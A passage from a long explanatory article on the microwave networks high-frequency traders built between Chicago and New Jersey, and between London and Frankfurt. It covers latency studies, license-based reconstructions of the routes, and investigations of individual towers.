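They doubled the rent to cover power, maintenance and staff, which puts operating costs at about $100 million over five years. Construction and five years of operation together come to roughly $250 million. Adding the reported $300 million for Spread Networks' fiber cable gives the total of more than $500 million in the abstract of the 2013 version. The abstract of the January 2014 manuscript omits that total, though Stanford Law School's page for the published article still includes it. More than half of the total is the press-reported cost of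 a fiber cable, so it is a poor measure of what firms spent on microwave.

The same paper separately estimates the construction cost at $160 million, based on 20 networks at $8 million each. This estimate includes routes that were still unfinished. The two estimates agree about as well as one could expect from such rough inputs.

Fewer hops reduced both delay and cost, so Laughlin and colleagues concluded that the faster networks were generally cheaper. Jefferson's route would have cost $5 million and Thought Transmissions' $20 million. AB Services was an exception. It had the fewest hops, but its path was so indirect that ten other routes had less excess latency.

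### Timing the reaction in New Jersey

None of this shows that a signal ever traveled over the towers, so Laughlin and colleagues used trading records for 558 days between April 27, 2010 and August 17, 2012. CME timestamped each E-Mini trade and offer to the millisecond. Nasdaq's records, made in Carteret, had timestamps to the nanosecond. A third set, from the New York Stock Exchange, covered SPY trades on all the US exchanges, also to the millisecond. The exchanges set their clocks by GPS, which is accurate to about 50 nanoseconds, so in principle the timestamps from Illinois and New Jersey are on the same time scale.

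A single E-Mini price change is of little use for measuring latency, because SPY orders change every few milliseconds for many reasons. The researchers therefore averaged over thousands of price changes. For each day, they found every millisecond in which the E-Mini's last traded price had risen. They then looked at Nasdaq's order book for SPY, the list of standing offers to buy and sell, in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after. They counted shares added to offers to buy or withdrawn from offers to sell as a response. They repeated this for price falls with the signs reversed and took the average at each delay.

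Activity unrelated to Chicago cancels out in such an average, leaving a curve that rises steeply a few milliseconds after zero and then declines slowly. On February 15, 2012, the average response in the seventh millisecond after an E-Mini price change was about 800 shares, with roughly 400 disappearing from one side of the book and 400 appearing on the other. A second curve, which used only trades that changed SPY's price, was noisier because most orders never lead to a trade.

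The same method gave sensible results for other securities. A fund designed to move in the opposite direction to the S&P 500 responded quickly and strongly. A gold fund and a Treasury bond fund, which the researchers chose because they should hardly follow the index, responded much more weakly.

To follow the delay over time, they recorded when the curve had accumulated 5%, 15% and 50% of its total for the day. The 5% point indicates how soon the fastest traders reacted. They also calculated how soon the response became too large to be chance. Both measures jumped around from day to day, by much more than statistical error would explain, probably because the mix of firms and strategies kept changing. The long-term trend was still clear:

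| Period | Change in the data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2010 | First responses after 7 to 8 ms | Older fiber, at 7.25 to 7.95 ms |
| Around August 2010 | Fall of 1 to 1.5 ms | Spread Networks' new cable |
| From about March 2011 | Gradual fall of about 2 ms | Microwave routes, and better prediction |
| Late January 2012 | Possible sudden drop | CME moved its customers' computers to Aurora |
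| Early July 2012 | Another drop | Possibly a new network with several users |
| August 2012 | First responses after 3 to 4 ms | Microwave routes, and better prediction |

The January drop in reaction time came from the move of CME customers' computers from downtown Chicago to Aurora on January 29, 2012. CME had matched trades in Aurora since about autumn 2010. Until the customers' computers moved there too, a firm whose microwave route began in Aurora may have had to wait for trade data to travel into the city and back out, a detour of up to half a millisecond. An analyst who did not know about the move could easily have attributed the drop to a new microwave link.

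Overall, the delay fell by about 3 ms, almost exactly the difference between the fastest older fiber, at 7.25 ms, and the estimate for Jefferson Microwave. The timestamps are too coarse to confirm such a close match. They divide time into whole milliseconds, and a delay of 4.85 ms produces responses in both the 4 ms and 5 ms bins. The measured delay also includes the time CME took to publish a trade and the time a computer in New Jersey took to act on it. Traders could sometimes avoid part of the publication delay, because an exchange told the buyer and seller about a trade before it told the public.

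The exchanges' clocks are another possible source of error. In the 2013 version, Laughlin and colleagues had to trust the exchanges' timestamps. In the 2014 version, they checked them using trades from September 18, 2013, when the Federal Reserve released a monetary policy decision at exactly 2 p.m. Some traders apparently had the news in advance but thought they could not legally act on it before then. On Nasdaq, $4.9 million of SPY changed hands in a single instant 0.39 ms after 2 p.m. At CME, heavy E-Mini trading began in the first millisecond after the hour. The two clocks must therefore have agreed to within about a millisecond. The test covers only one afternoon, thirteen months after the trading data end, but an undetected clock error large enough to explain a 3 ms trend now seems unlikely.

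### Responses that seem to outrun light

From late 2011, some of the reaction in New Jersey came less than 3.93 ms after the trade in Chicago. Light could not have covered the distance in that time, so the traders who reacted this early cannot have been responding to the trade. This early part of the reaction grew during 2012.

The most likely explanation is prediction. CME publishes the offers in its order book as well as completed trades, and the balance of offers often shifts shortly before the price does. In the 2014 version, Laughlin and colleagues found that this shift averaged about 10 contracts, net, over the 10 ms before a price-changing trade. Suppose that buyers begin to outnumber sellers in Aurora 5 ms before the E-Mini's price rises. News of the imbalance can reach Carteret by microwave in a little over 4 ms, before the price in Aurora moves. A program there predicts the rise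 and buys SPY. The study measures time from the E-Mini trade, so the purchase appears to have come before the trade that seems to have caused it.

The study's other explanation is scheduling. A firm with computers at both exchanges can set them to trade at the same GPS time, so no signal has to pass between them at that moment. The data do not identify the firms behind the orders, so the study can't tell which explanation is right. A constant clock error probably isn't the cause, because it should have produced early responses from the beginning, and there were none in 2010.

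These early responses make the timestamps less useful as a test of the licenses. A response after 5 ms is too fast for any fiber of the time, but a program could have produced it by guessing correctly from order-book data received over fiber. Laughlin and colleagues accept that better prediction is hard to separate from faster communication. Angel wrote in 2014 that they had shown trades in New Jersey following quotes in Chicago at close to the speed-of-light limit. The timing fits that description, but some of the fastest trades were probably guesses.

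### Which of the licensed links were working

Rain can help distinguish traders who depended on radio from those who relied on buried fiber and good predictions, because only the radio users should lose their advantage in a storm. Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, compared trading in 2011 and 2012 with rainfall and snowfall at 83 weather stations along the corridor, in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample was 100 exchange-traded funds, including SPY.

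Shkilko and Sokolov measured price impact, which is how far the price moves in a trade's direction after the trade. A large price impact suggests that the trader knew something the market maker did not. During the heaviest precipitation, price impact fell by about 7%, and there were fewer trades. Storms that hit only Ohio had the same effect, so gloomy weather in New York or Chicago was not the cause. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming had no effect. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020, *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, keeps the central result that trading costs fall when weather interrupts the networks.

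This is good evidence that traders were using radio in 2011 and 2012. The effect is small partly because the rainfall measure is crude. About a tenth of all intervals counted as heavy precipitation, whereas McKay Brothers (2013) reported that its network had been down for 1% of trading hours during the previous December and January. At least one good network must have been running during many of the intervals that Shkilko and Sokolov treated as disruptions.

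The rain test also stopped working once one provider began selling prices carried over its microwave network to anyone who subscribed, in the winter of 2012–13. Shkilko and Sokolov found no effect of rain after that, because there was no longer a small group of fast traders to slow down. Their measure also adds up rain over the whole corridor, so it can't show which route failed. Studying a storm that crossed one network and missed another might show this, but the routes run close together and Shkilko and Sokolov did not try it.

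The evidence for Jefferson Microwave is more direct. In the 2014 version, Laughlin and colleagues trace its license to McKay Brothers. The company announced in February 2013 that its first long route had been carrying customers' trades since July 2012, and the trade publication A-Team Insight gives the same month. This matches the drop in early July 2012, which Laughlin and colleagues, in the version that followed the November 2012 draft, had tentatively attributed to an unnamed new network with several users.

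McKay Brothers also published a round-trip latency of 8.27 ms between Aurora and Secaucus, or about 4.14 ms each way, compared with the 4.19 ms calculated from the license files. The November 2012 draft gave 4.2 ms as the lower end of its range eleven weeks before McKay's announcement, so the researchers cannot have adjusted that estimate to fit. Such an adjustment can't be ruled out for the 4.13 ms estimate in the 2014 version, which assumes 7 microseconds per radio and came out after McKay published its figure.

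The announcement may also explain why the 2014 version gives a longer distance between Aurora and Carteret than the 2013 version. McKay's first route ended in Newark and Secaucus. Jefferson's geodesic of 1,187 km matches the distance from Aurora to Secaucus (1,186 km) much better than the distance to Carteret. The 2014 version seems to have mistaken the length of Jefferson's route for the distance to Nasdaq in Carteret.

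Two further comparisons weakly support the reconstruction. *Humans cannot compete on speed, it's as simple as that* (2013), a blog's copy of a news article, includes a table of figures credited to *Wired*. The table gives the length of McKay's route as 744 miles (1,197 km), within 2 km of the length from the license files. It also lists a round trip of 9 ms for late 2012. If that figure isn't just rounded, the network took about 4.5 ms each way before its upgrade, and the license-based estimate understated the latency for its first months. Traders whom MacKenzie interviewed for the London Review of Books agreed with the ranking, and he wrote in 2014 that McKay owned the fastest link between Aurora and New Jersey.

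The evidence for the other fourteen routes is much weaker. The start of the response curve reflects the fastest traders, so once one network delivers prices in 4.2 ms, another that takes 5.2 ms has no visible effect there. The timestamps would look the same whether SW Networks was operating, half built or abandoned in August 2012. They also don't show how many firms shared a route, and they wouldn't reveal a fast network missing from the license files, because its trades would look like those of firms that were predicting prices.

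The routes' opening dates are also uncertain, because they assume that licensing and construction took 6 to 12 months, a figure Laughlin and colleagues called "very approximate". Jefferson fits this assumption, with a first filing in August 2011 and customers trading about eleven months later, but no other route has a known opening date. Applying the assumption to the first filings in the table gives between six and eleven routes in service by August 17, 2012, the last day of the trading data. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that up to half a dozen were in service that spring and summer, and expected that a number of the fifteen were still under construction.

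The first route is just as hard to date. AB Services began filing on September 22, 2010, so if it also took six to twelve months to start operating, it went live between March and September 2011. Reaction times began to fall around March. Shkilko and Sokolov, however, say the first network was operating at the end of 2010. If that was AB Services, it took about three months from its first filing, half the minimum that Laughlin and colleagues allowed. Its builder could have started work on the towers before filing, or the first network could have been one that is not among the fifteen. The trading data can't resolve the discrepancy because reaction times fell too gradually to show when any one link switched on.

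## The 2020 automated reconstruction and eight years of license history

The 2012 maps showed the corridor on a single day. In 2020 Laughlin and four networking researchers, including Bhattacherjee, automated the mapping and published their program, HFTNetView, and its data. The program uses the dates in the license files, so it can draw a network as it stood on any past day. They presented the results at the Internet Measurement Conference that October.

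### From a circle around Aurora to nine networks

The program collects its data from the FCC's public search pages, and a patient person could do the same by hand:

1. Search the ULS for every license within 10 km of CME's data center in Aurora.
2. Keep the licenses with service code MG (the private Microwave Industrial/Business Pool) and station class FXO (operational fixed). In 2020 these belonged to 57 licensees.
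3. Drop every licensee with fewer than 11 license filings. This left 29.
4. For each remaining licensee, open all its licenses and copy the grant, cancellation and termination dates, the tower coordinates and heights, and the frequencies.
5. Pick a date, and keep the licenses that the FCC had granted by then and that had not yet ended.
6. Treat each tower as a point and each hop as a line between two points. Two hops connect if they have a tower in common.
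7. Add a straight fiber cable from each data center to the network's towers within 50 km.
8. Find the fastest path from Aurora to each New Jersey data center.

The cutoff in the third step is based on the distance between New Jersey and Aurora, which is more than 1,100 km. To cover that distance, a network with ten towers or fewer would need hops of over 100 km, which the researchers considered too inefficient.

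Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WRCL929* shows the kind of license where the search starts. It lists one transmitting site, called "CME", on Diehl Road in Aurora, and three receivers to the east. Their coordinates place them about 22, 55 and 57 km away. Radyn's *Path 7 of Microwave License WRCL929* covers the 55 km hop and gives the call sign at its far end, WQTX877, so an analyst can open that license next. The program can draw three lines from this one license, and they may belong to different branches of a network.

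The last step is needed because the networks branch. The program gives every line a travel time, at about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer in air and 5 in fiber, and applies Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. The algorithm starts at Aurora with a time of zero and calculates when a signal would reach each neighboring tower. It takes the remaining tower with the earliest arrival time, treats that time as final, and checks whether any other tower can be reached sooner through it. It repeats this until the time for the data center in New Jersey is final. No later path can improve on a final time, because every extra line adds to the delay.

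On April 1, 2020, nine of the 29 licensees had a complete path to the Equinix NY4 data center in Secaucus. Some of the other twenty were still building their networks or taking them down. The table gives the latency for each complete network. The last two columns are calculated from these results. One converts the time above the 3.955 ms minimum into extra distance in air, and the other adds 3 microseconds of radio delay per tower.

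| Licensee | Towers | Latency from path alone | Extra distance | Latency with 3 microseconds per tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | 25 | 3.96171 ms | 2 km | 4.037 ms |
| Pierce Broadband | 29 | 3.96209 ms | 2 km | 4.049 ms |
| Jefferson Microwave | 22 | 3.96597 ms | 3 km | 4.032 ms |
| Blueline Comm | 29 | 3.96940 ms | 4 km | 4.056 ms |
| Webline Holdings | 27 | 3.97157 ms | 5 km | 4.053 ms |
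| AQ2AT | 29 | 4.01101 ms | 17 km | 4.098 ms |
| Wireless Internetwork | 33 | 4.12246 ms | 50 km | 4.221 ms |
| GTT Americas | 28 | 4.24241 ms | 86 km | 4.326 ms |
| SW Networks | 74 | 4.44530 ms | 147 km | 4.667 ms |

New Line also had the shortest path to the other two data centers. Its path to the New York Stock Exchange in Mahwah was 8.1 microseconds faster than Jefferson's. New Line, Webline and Jefferson were within one microsecond of each other on the path to Nasdaq in Carteret.

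### How much the ranking can bear

The method is not precise enough to justify five decimal places. New Line beat Pierce to Secaucus by 0.38 microseconds, which is equivalent to 114 m of path in air or 76 m of fiber. The program assumes that the cable between the last tower and the data center runs straight. If New Line's cable went around a parking lot and Pierce's did not, the order could change.

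Radios matter more. The program leaves out the delay they add, because the license files do not give it. Jefferson has a longer path than New Line but fewer towers, so it would win if each radio were slow enough:

Jefferson's extra path time: 3.96597 − 3.96171 = 0.00426 ms, or 4.26 microseconds

New Line's extra towers: 25 − 22 = 3

break-even delay: 4.26 / 3 ≈ 1.4 microseconds per tower

If both networks used the same radios and each radio added more than 1.4 microseconds of delay, Jefferson would be faster. Pierce, which has seven more towers than Jefferson, would become slower than Jefferson at 0.6 microseconds per radio.

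Operators' advertised latencies give a rough idea of the real delay. In February 2013 McKay's network, which runs on Jefferson's licenses, took 4.135 ms each way to Secaucus, according to McKay Brothers' *Press Releases*. Light needs 3.99 ms to cover the 1,196 km that Laughlin and colleagues measured for the route. The difference is about 7 microseconds per hop over 20 hops. Quincy Data, which sells market data over McKay's network, reported in *Live at NY5* (2015) that the one-way time to NY5, another data center in Secaucus, was 4.056 ms by June 2015. That leaves about 4 microseconds per tower if the route was already as short as in 2020, and less if it was longer.

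Later figures come close to the break-even point. The Cato Institute's review gives 3.98 ms for the best links in 2016. Compared with New Line's 2020 paths, with 25 towers, that would leave a delay of 0.7 microseconds per tower if the figure refers to Secaucus and about 2 if it refers to Carteret. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2022), a proposal to speed up the internet with microwave links, puts the delay at a few microseconds per tower. It also mentions a trading network of about 20 links that runs within 1% of the time light would need, a margin of roughly 40 microseconds, or at most 2 per link.

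Most of these estimates are above 1.4 microseconds, so Jefferson probably would have been faster with identical radios. But the networks may well have used different ones. If New Line's radios added 1 microsecond each and Jefferson's added 2, New Line would have been faster by 23 microseconds, over five times what it saved by having a shorter path.

### Eight years of grants and cancellations

The researchers ran the program for January 1 of each year from 2013 to 2019 and for April 1, 2020. Over that time, the latency of the shortest path to Secaucus fell from 4.00 ms to 3.962 ms, and the path went from roughly 13 km longer than the geodesic to 2 km longer. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the order of the networks was still changing after so many years of competition between fixed endpoints.

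New Line received 55 FCC licenses in 2015, and on January 1, 2016, it had 95 active licenses and a complete path. It kept adding licenses at a high rate through 2016 and 2017, and by 2018 it had the shortest route to Secaucus. Maps of the network in 2016 and 2020 show that it also added parallel chains of towers, so the signal could be routed around a failed link.

National Tower Company's records cover its whole life cycle. It collected licenses quickly in 2013 to complete its first route. Its total rose only slightly in 2014, but the individual records for that year include both new grants and cancellations, because the company was replacing some towers with better ones to shorten its path. It then cancelled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared from the corridor.

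Pierce Broadband first appears on the latency chart in April 2020, already in second place, and it had by far the fewest active licenses of the four surviving networks on the chart. Its arrival seems sudden partly because the chart includes only complete routes. A company can spend years collecting towers and stay off the chart until its last hop has a license. Someone looking for new networks would do better to watch for unfinished chains that are growing along the geodesic.

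Only three of the fifteen licensees from 2012 are among the nine from 2020:

| Licensee | Hops, 2012 | Excess distance, 2012 | Towers, 2020 | Extra distance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | 20 | 9 km | 22 | 3 km |
| Webline Holdings | 32 | 14 km | 27 | 5 km |
| SW Networks | 77 | 150 km | 74 | 147 km |

Jefferson and Webline improved their routes, while SW Networks' route hardly changed. Two programs written years apart measured nearly the same detour for SW Networks, which is a modest check on both reconstructions. This check can't reveal errors in the filings, because both programs used them.

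Some of the networks behind the other twelve names may have been sold rather than closed. WatersTechnology's *CFN Buys Microwave Network to Enter Chicago-NY RF Data Fray* reports that CFN, which sells market data and network services, bought a complete microwave network from an unnamed high-frequency trading firm in July 2014. HFTNetView groups licenses by licensee and does not record transfers. If a buyer takes over the existing licenses, the program will probably attribute the network's whole history to the buyer. If the buyer applies for new licenses on the same towers, one network will seem to close and another to open. World Class Wireless may have survived in some form under New Line's name, though the only hint is an e-mail address.

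The dates are also less exact than they look. A network may have started before its last grant and may have stopped carrying data well before its owner cancelled the licenses. National Tower Company gave up the route no later than when it cancelled its licenses.

### Webline's slower route

Webline was consistently among the five fastest networks to all three data centers, but in 2020 it was 10 microseconds behind New Line to Secaucus, 117 to Mahwah and 0.8 to Carteret. It is odd that a network with those times stayed in business when the fastest takes nearly everything. Bhattacherjee and colleagues thought Webline survived because it was reliable, though they admitted that without inside knowledge this was partly speculation.

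They compared the two networks on three measures. The first, alternate path availability, is the fraction of links that can fail while the rest of the network still delivers a signal within 5% of the minimum time. The other two are hop length and frequency, which matter because shorter hops and lower frequencies are more reliable in bad weather.

| Measure | New Line | Webline |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate path availability, Secaucus | 54% | 85% |
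| Alternate path availability, Mahwah | 58% | 92% |
| Alternate path availability, Carteret | 30% | 80% |
| Median hop on paths to Secaucus | 48.5 km | 36 km |
| Main band on the shortest path to Secaucus | 11 GHz | 6 GHz |

More than 94% of the frequencies on Webline's shortest path were below 7 GHz. New Line used the 6 GHz band mainly on its backup paths, where it made up at least 18% of the frequencies. This would let New Line run its fastest path at 11 GHz in good weather and switch to a slower, more dependable path in a storm.

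The availability figures show whether a network can keep running, but they are weak evidence of whether it can still win trades. Five percent of 3.955 ms is about 198 microseconds, twenty times the gap between the two networks on the Secaucus route. A backup path that slow is still far faster than fiber, but it would lose to any rival whose main path was working.

Five of the nine networks scored zero on the Secaucus route, for two different reasons. Blueline, AQ2AT and Wireless Internetwork scored zero because losing any link would have pushed them over the limit or cut the route. GTT Americas and SW Networks were over the limit even with every link working, so they would have scored zero however many spare towers they had. Pierce, which ranked close to New Line, scored only 7%.

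Hop length and frequency support the reliability explanation more directly. Shkilko and Sokolov had found that storms took away the fastest traders' advantage, so a trader had good reason to pay for a second network that held up better in rain. Trading records from March 2019 are consistent with this. In *cISP*, Bhattacherjee and colleagues measured how long the options exchange in Secaucus took to respond to trades at CME over 97.5 hours of trading. The main response never took longer than 4.3 ms in any 15-minute interval, even on days of severe wind and rain, so at least one microwave network was always running.

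The delay tended to rise by tens of microseconds in bad weather, though the correlation was weak (0.24 for wind and 0.16 for rain). Traffic moving to longer backup paths, traders switching from New Line to Webline, and extra error correction would each have this effect. The trading records don't show which network carried the news. A proper test would have to compare Webline and New Line during the same storm.

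### Networks the search could miss

The method's most serious gap is its handling of networks that file under several names. The researchers warn that a network with two filers would look like two separate networks. The program could also miss such a network entirely, because its search starts with licensees that have a site near Aurora. If one company files for the western towers and another for the eastern ones, the program never collects the eastern half. The western half alone doesn't form a complete route, so the network drops out of the results. The program could have missed the operator that used three licensees in 2012 for this reason.

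New Line's maps show a single hop in the south that connects to nothing and, near Sunbury, Pennsylvania, some links that make a long detour. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suggest that another company may hold the neighboring licenses, that the links may serve local customers, or that New Line was building a future route. Searching around the New Jersey data centers too and joining hops from all licensees would find many networks divided among licensees, but it would also produce false networks because competitors rent space on the same towers.

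McKay Brothers shows how one firm can appear under more than one name. According to *cISP*, which gives no date, the FCC's database listed McKay Brothers, LLC as the operator of a 96 km hop from Chicago across Lake Michigan to Galien, Michigan, part of a 1,183 km route. The hop's western end is about 52 km from CME's data center in Aurora, so a search around Aurora would not return that license. The route is too long to be a fairly direct line from downtown Chicago, so it probably had other towers nearer Aurora, licensed in McKay's name or someone else's.

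The 10 km circle looks inconsistent with the 50 km that the program allows for fiber. A network whose last tower stood 20 km from the data center could have a complete path and never enter the search. How much this matters depends on the cost of the extra fiber, which is about 1.7 microseconds per kilometer compared with air:

last tower at 10 km: 3.955 + 0.017 = 3.972 ms

last tower at 50 km: 3.955 + 0.083 = 4.038 ms

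These times assume that the rest of the route is perfectly straight. Even then, a network with its last tower just outside the circle would only match Webline, in fifth place. The search is therefore unlikely to have missed a leader for this reason, but it could have missed a network faster than Wireless Internetwork, GTT Americas or SW Networks. The leading firms' behavior also suggests that a missed leader is unlikely. BloombergQuint's *The Gazillion-Dollar Standoff Over Two High-Frequency Trading Towers* describes how they put their dishes as close to the Aurora data center as they could, to shorten the underground cable.

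The minimum of 11 filings is safer. A two-way network normally has a license at each tower, so ten filings would mean about ten towers. Even with 50 km of fiber at each end, the nine hops between them would have to cover about 1,075 km, or nearly 120 km each. A complete network with a single filer is therefore unlikely to fall below the minimum. However, the minimum could exclude the western part of a divided network if that part had only a few towers.

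Other license classes are harder to judge. Radyn's *Path 1 of Microwave License WQUG600* lists a Nebraska link under service code CF, which covers fixed point-to-point links run by common carriers. HFTNetView's search excludes this class. A company selling capacity to trading firms might have used it, but McKay sells to anyone and Jefferson's licenses are in the private class. Bhattacherjee and colleagues do not count the CF licenses near Aurora, and repeating the search with that code would settle the question.

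The program also misses links on unlicensed frequencies, which the researchers thought unlikely on such a crowded corridor, and links already running under a pending application. These errors all make the count too low. The count could also be too high if a company kept its licenses after shutting down a route. The nine networks are best read as nine complete sets of licenses, and the search may have missed other networks.

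### Checks from inside a network

Bhattacherjee and colleagues do not report that any operator confirmed their maps. The closest thing to a check came from *cISP*, another project by the same group. The operator of one of the fastest networks between Chicago and New Jersey let the group send test data over it on eleven Saturdays between November 2019 and October 2020. In 72 hours of tests, weather degraded the link for 12 hours, and maintenance or other problems took it down for 4. The round trip for small packets was always 7.7 ms.

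That result can't be compared with New Line's 3.96171 ms. Light takes 7.91 ms to travel from Aurora to Secaucus and back, so a signal could not have made the trip in 7.7 ms. The paper also gives the distance between the two data centers as 1,139.5 km, while the 2020 paper gives 1,186 km. The 7.7 ms and 1,139.5 km figures both fit a test that started in downtown Chicago. In 2014, A-Team Insight reported a round trip of 7.84 ms between NY4 and a downtown Chicago data center at 350 East Cermak Road. In 2015, Quincy Data advertised 3.885 ms each way to NY5, or 7.77 ms round trip. The tests show that at least one network carried signals at nearly the speed of light around the date of the maps. The paper names neither the operator nor its towers, so the result can't be matched to a row of the ranking.

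Some of the researchers write in *cISP* that they had used their own route-planning software to design networks, at least four of which were in service, including routes between data centers where exchanges match trades. This experience makes their assumptions about towers and hops more credible. They don't say whether they had helped design any of the nine networks.

### Running the program again

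Later work by the group reuses the 2020 results without updating them. Laughlin's blog post *a project outcomes report*, a summary for the agency that funded the research, repeats the nine networks and New Line's latency and reprints the two New Line maps. *cISP* uses the license database only for McKay's long hop.

Anyone repeating the study could find candidate licensees in a ready-made list instead of through the FCC's search pages. Data Rescue Project's *HIFLD OPEN Microwave Service Towers* (2025) is an August 2025 copy of a government extract of the ULS that covers microwave transmitters. The Jackson County government's version, *Microwave Service Towers*, plots the transmitters as points and carries the FCC's warning that the data come without any warranty and are not for engineering work. The points do not show which towers exchange signals, so the analyst would still need the FCC's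 own files to draw the hops.

Repeating the reconstruction now would be especially informative. Licenses last ten years, so any of the 55 that New Line received in 2015 and had not already given up came up for renewal in 2025. The FCC's records should show which of those links New Line still considered worth keeping.

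## Site visits, planning files and interviews in Europe and at Aurora

The 2020 maps showed nine complete networks between Aurora and New Jersey, but gave little idea of which firms owned them. Investigators identified several of the owners by visiting towers, reading planning and court files, and talking to people in the business. Much of this work concerned Europe, where trading firms were competing to send data fastest between London and Frankfurt. A route there crosses several countries, each of which licenses its own radio links.

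### The tower at Houtem

The most detailed European investigation is *HFT in my backyard*, a 2014 series of blog posts by the anthropologist Alexandre Laumonier. He mapped the towers that trading firms used between Frankfurt, home of the futures exchange Eurex, and two data centers outside London, in Slough and Basildon. Jump, DRW and the Dutch firms Optiver and Flow Traders also ran links to Cornwall, where a transatlantic cable could carry their data toward Chicago.

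One of the towers, which Bloomberg had already written about, was at Houtem in Belgium, near the French border. The US Army built it in the 1970s and sold it to Belgium in 2006. The Belgian finance ministry put it up for auction in December 2012. Officials would not give Laumonier the retired auctioneer's phone number, but he found someone else who had attended. This witness said that bidding started at €255,000 and that the government would have been happy with €400,000. Three and a half hours later, Jump had bought the tower for €5 million. A losing bidder then asked Jump, "Can't we arrange?", probably hoping to rent bandwidth or space for a dish.

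An auction is good evidence of who owns a tower, though agents can bid for others. The auctioneer did not know who the bidders really were, and Laumonier thought one of them, a law firm, was acting for a competitor. His account of the bidding also depends on one unnamed witness.

Laumonier explained the purchase mainly by the tower's height of 243 m. Jump used it for an 87.8 km hop across the English Channel at about 7.45 GHz, apparently to Swingate, on the cliffs near Dover. Laughlin and colleagues' formulas give the clearance this hop needs at its midpoint:

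Earth's bulge: 87.8² / (50 × 4/3) ≈ 116 m

Fresnel clearance: 8.7 × √(87.8 / 7.45) ≈ 30 m

The beam must therefore pass about 146 m above the sea halfway across. The cliffs are 141 m high, so even with the English dish at ground level, a dish 151 m up at Houtem would be enough. But the amount the air bends the beam varies. With no bending at all, the bulge would be 154 m and the dish at Houtem would have to be about 227 m up, close to the top of the tower. The extra height may have made the link more reliable in bad conditions. It is still hard to see why this was worth €5 million when most of Jump's competitors crossed from Dunkirk without owning such a tower, and Laumonier found nobody who could explain the price.

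### Dossiers and dishes

Laumonier complained that Belgium's radio regulators were not transparent, but he found enough individual dossiers to piece together parts of several routes. They placed Jump at these sites:

| Site | Other trading networks there |
|---|---|
| Flobecq, another former US Army tower | Flow Traders and Optiver |
| Hannut | Optiver |
| Liège | None on the same tower; Vigilant Global and McKay Brothers within 1.07 km |

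Two dossiers on Hannut, from February 2012 and February 2013, showed that Jump had added a third dish in between. Dossiers like these can prove that a firm had equipment on a tower and roughly when the equipment arrived, but not what it carried.

He then visited some of the towers. People in the industry, including Jump's competitors, had told him how to do it discreetly. He parked far away, walked across the fields with binoculars and a camera, and checked his position on his phone. At Houtem he photographed three dishes. A picture from the time of the Bloomberg story had shown two, so he concluded that Jump had put up the third between early July and early September 2014. He also walked into the equipment rooms after a workman left the doors open. He didn't publish most of the photographs he took there because he had been on private property, so readers can't check what he saw inside.

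At Wavre, near Brussels, he identified three large Jump dishes on a 250 m tower belonging to the broadcaster RTBF. Two pointed toward Hannut. He could not tell whether the third pointed toward Flobecq or Oostvleteren, which lie in roughly the same direction.

A dish faces the tower at the other end of its hop, so its bearing is a clue to where the route goes next. Laumonier does not explain how he judged bearings. *Mapping microwave relay links from video* (2014), a blog post about ordinary relay links, describes one method. The observer circles the tower while filming it and recording positions, then uses the line of the dish's outer casing to estimate which way the dish faces. Ideally, a drone would film from a constant height and distance.

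The bearing estimate has to be very accurate to identify a distant tower. An error of one degree misplaces the far end of a 50 km hop by about 870 m, and an error of five degrees misplaces it by 4.4 km. The towers at Liège would be at most 1.2 degrees apart when seen from 50 km away. A rough bearing can therefore support a path that an analyst already has from a license or dossier, but it is much less useful for finding an unknown tower.

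A dish also does not prove that a link is working. In May 2014 somebody set fire to the Wavre tower and burned the cables. RTBF put up a temporary 50 m mast for its own equipment and the mobile operators', but it was too low for Jump, whose dishes stayed on the tower. Anyone who photographed them in the following days would probably have recorded a complete set of dishes on a link that was down.

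Laumonier also wondered whether Jump, Optiver and Vigilant really used the licensed paths between Newhaven and the Isle of Wight that he had included on his map. An anonymous reader warned that firms had reserved spectrum for networks they had not built, including some hops that looked physically impossible. Another reader replied that some of those hops were possible with improved equipment.

### Who used Jump's network

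Laumonier discovered that Jump shared its network with Perseus, which sold bandwidth to its own customers, and with another data provider he could not name.

He used an example to show why sharing a link matters. On a link that carries 100 megabits per second, a 64-byte message takes about 6 microseconds to send. If four customers react to the same news, the first customer's message takes 6 microseconds. The second starts 2 microseconds later and has to wait for the first, so its message takes 10. The third starts 1 microsecond after that and takes 15, and the fourth, starting just behind the third, takes 21.

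Laumonier concluded that Jump would always be faster than Perseus's customers. The example alone does not prove this, because an owner who joined the same queue would also have to wait. To always be faster, Jump would need to give its own messages priority or restrict its customers. For instance, a customer limited to 10 megabits per second could send only about one message every 60 microseconds. Either way, firms using the same towers can have different latencies, and a latency calculated from the license files applies at best to the firm whose messages are sent first.

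The brokerage blog post *Hi Manoj!* (Themis Trading, 2014) gives the number of towers Laumonier had attributed to each network by September 2014:

| Network | Towers |
|---|---|
| Jump Trading | 45 |
| Vigilant Global | 22 |
| Optiver | 18 |
| Latent Networks | 13 |
| McKay Brothers | 13 |
| Flow Traders | 7 |

The figures are better read as the number of sites each firm used than as the number it owned. Themis Trading describes these firms as the towers' owners, but this must be wrong for many of the towers, since RTBF owned the one at Wavre and three firms shared the one at Flobecq. The figures are also a poor guide to speed. McKay needed fewer towers than firms that continued to Cornwall because it was interested only in the route between Frankfurt and London, and Laumonier wrote that Jump was not the fastest despite its tower at Houtem.

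### Two masts at Richborough

The geodesic from London to Frankfurt crosses the English coast near Richborough, in Kent. According to MacKenzie, the sea crossing there is too long for ordinary towers, so the competing networks crossed farther south. The detour added about 10 microseconds, equivalent to 3 km of extra path.

Vigilant Global, DRW's network company, tried to remove this detour. In 2015 the British regulator granted it radio licenses for the Richborough area, although no tower there could hold its dishes, according to *The Case of the Small English Town vs The Large HFT Tower* (Themis Trading, 2016). Anyone who compared the licenses with a list of existing towers could have guessed that Vigilant planned to build one. The company then had to apply for planning permission, which revealed far more than the licenses had.

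The application was for a 322 m steel lattice mast with nine anchor points at the former Richborough Power Station. RSP's *Manston Safeguarding Review* (2017), a consultant's report, repeats these details because it assessed whether the mast would endanger flights if nearby Manston Airport reopened.

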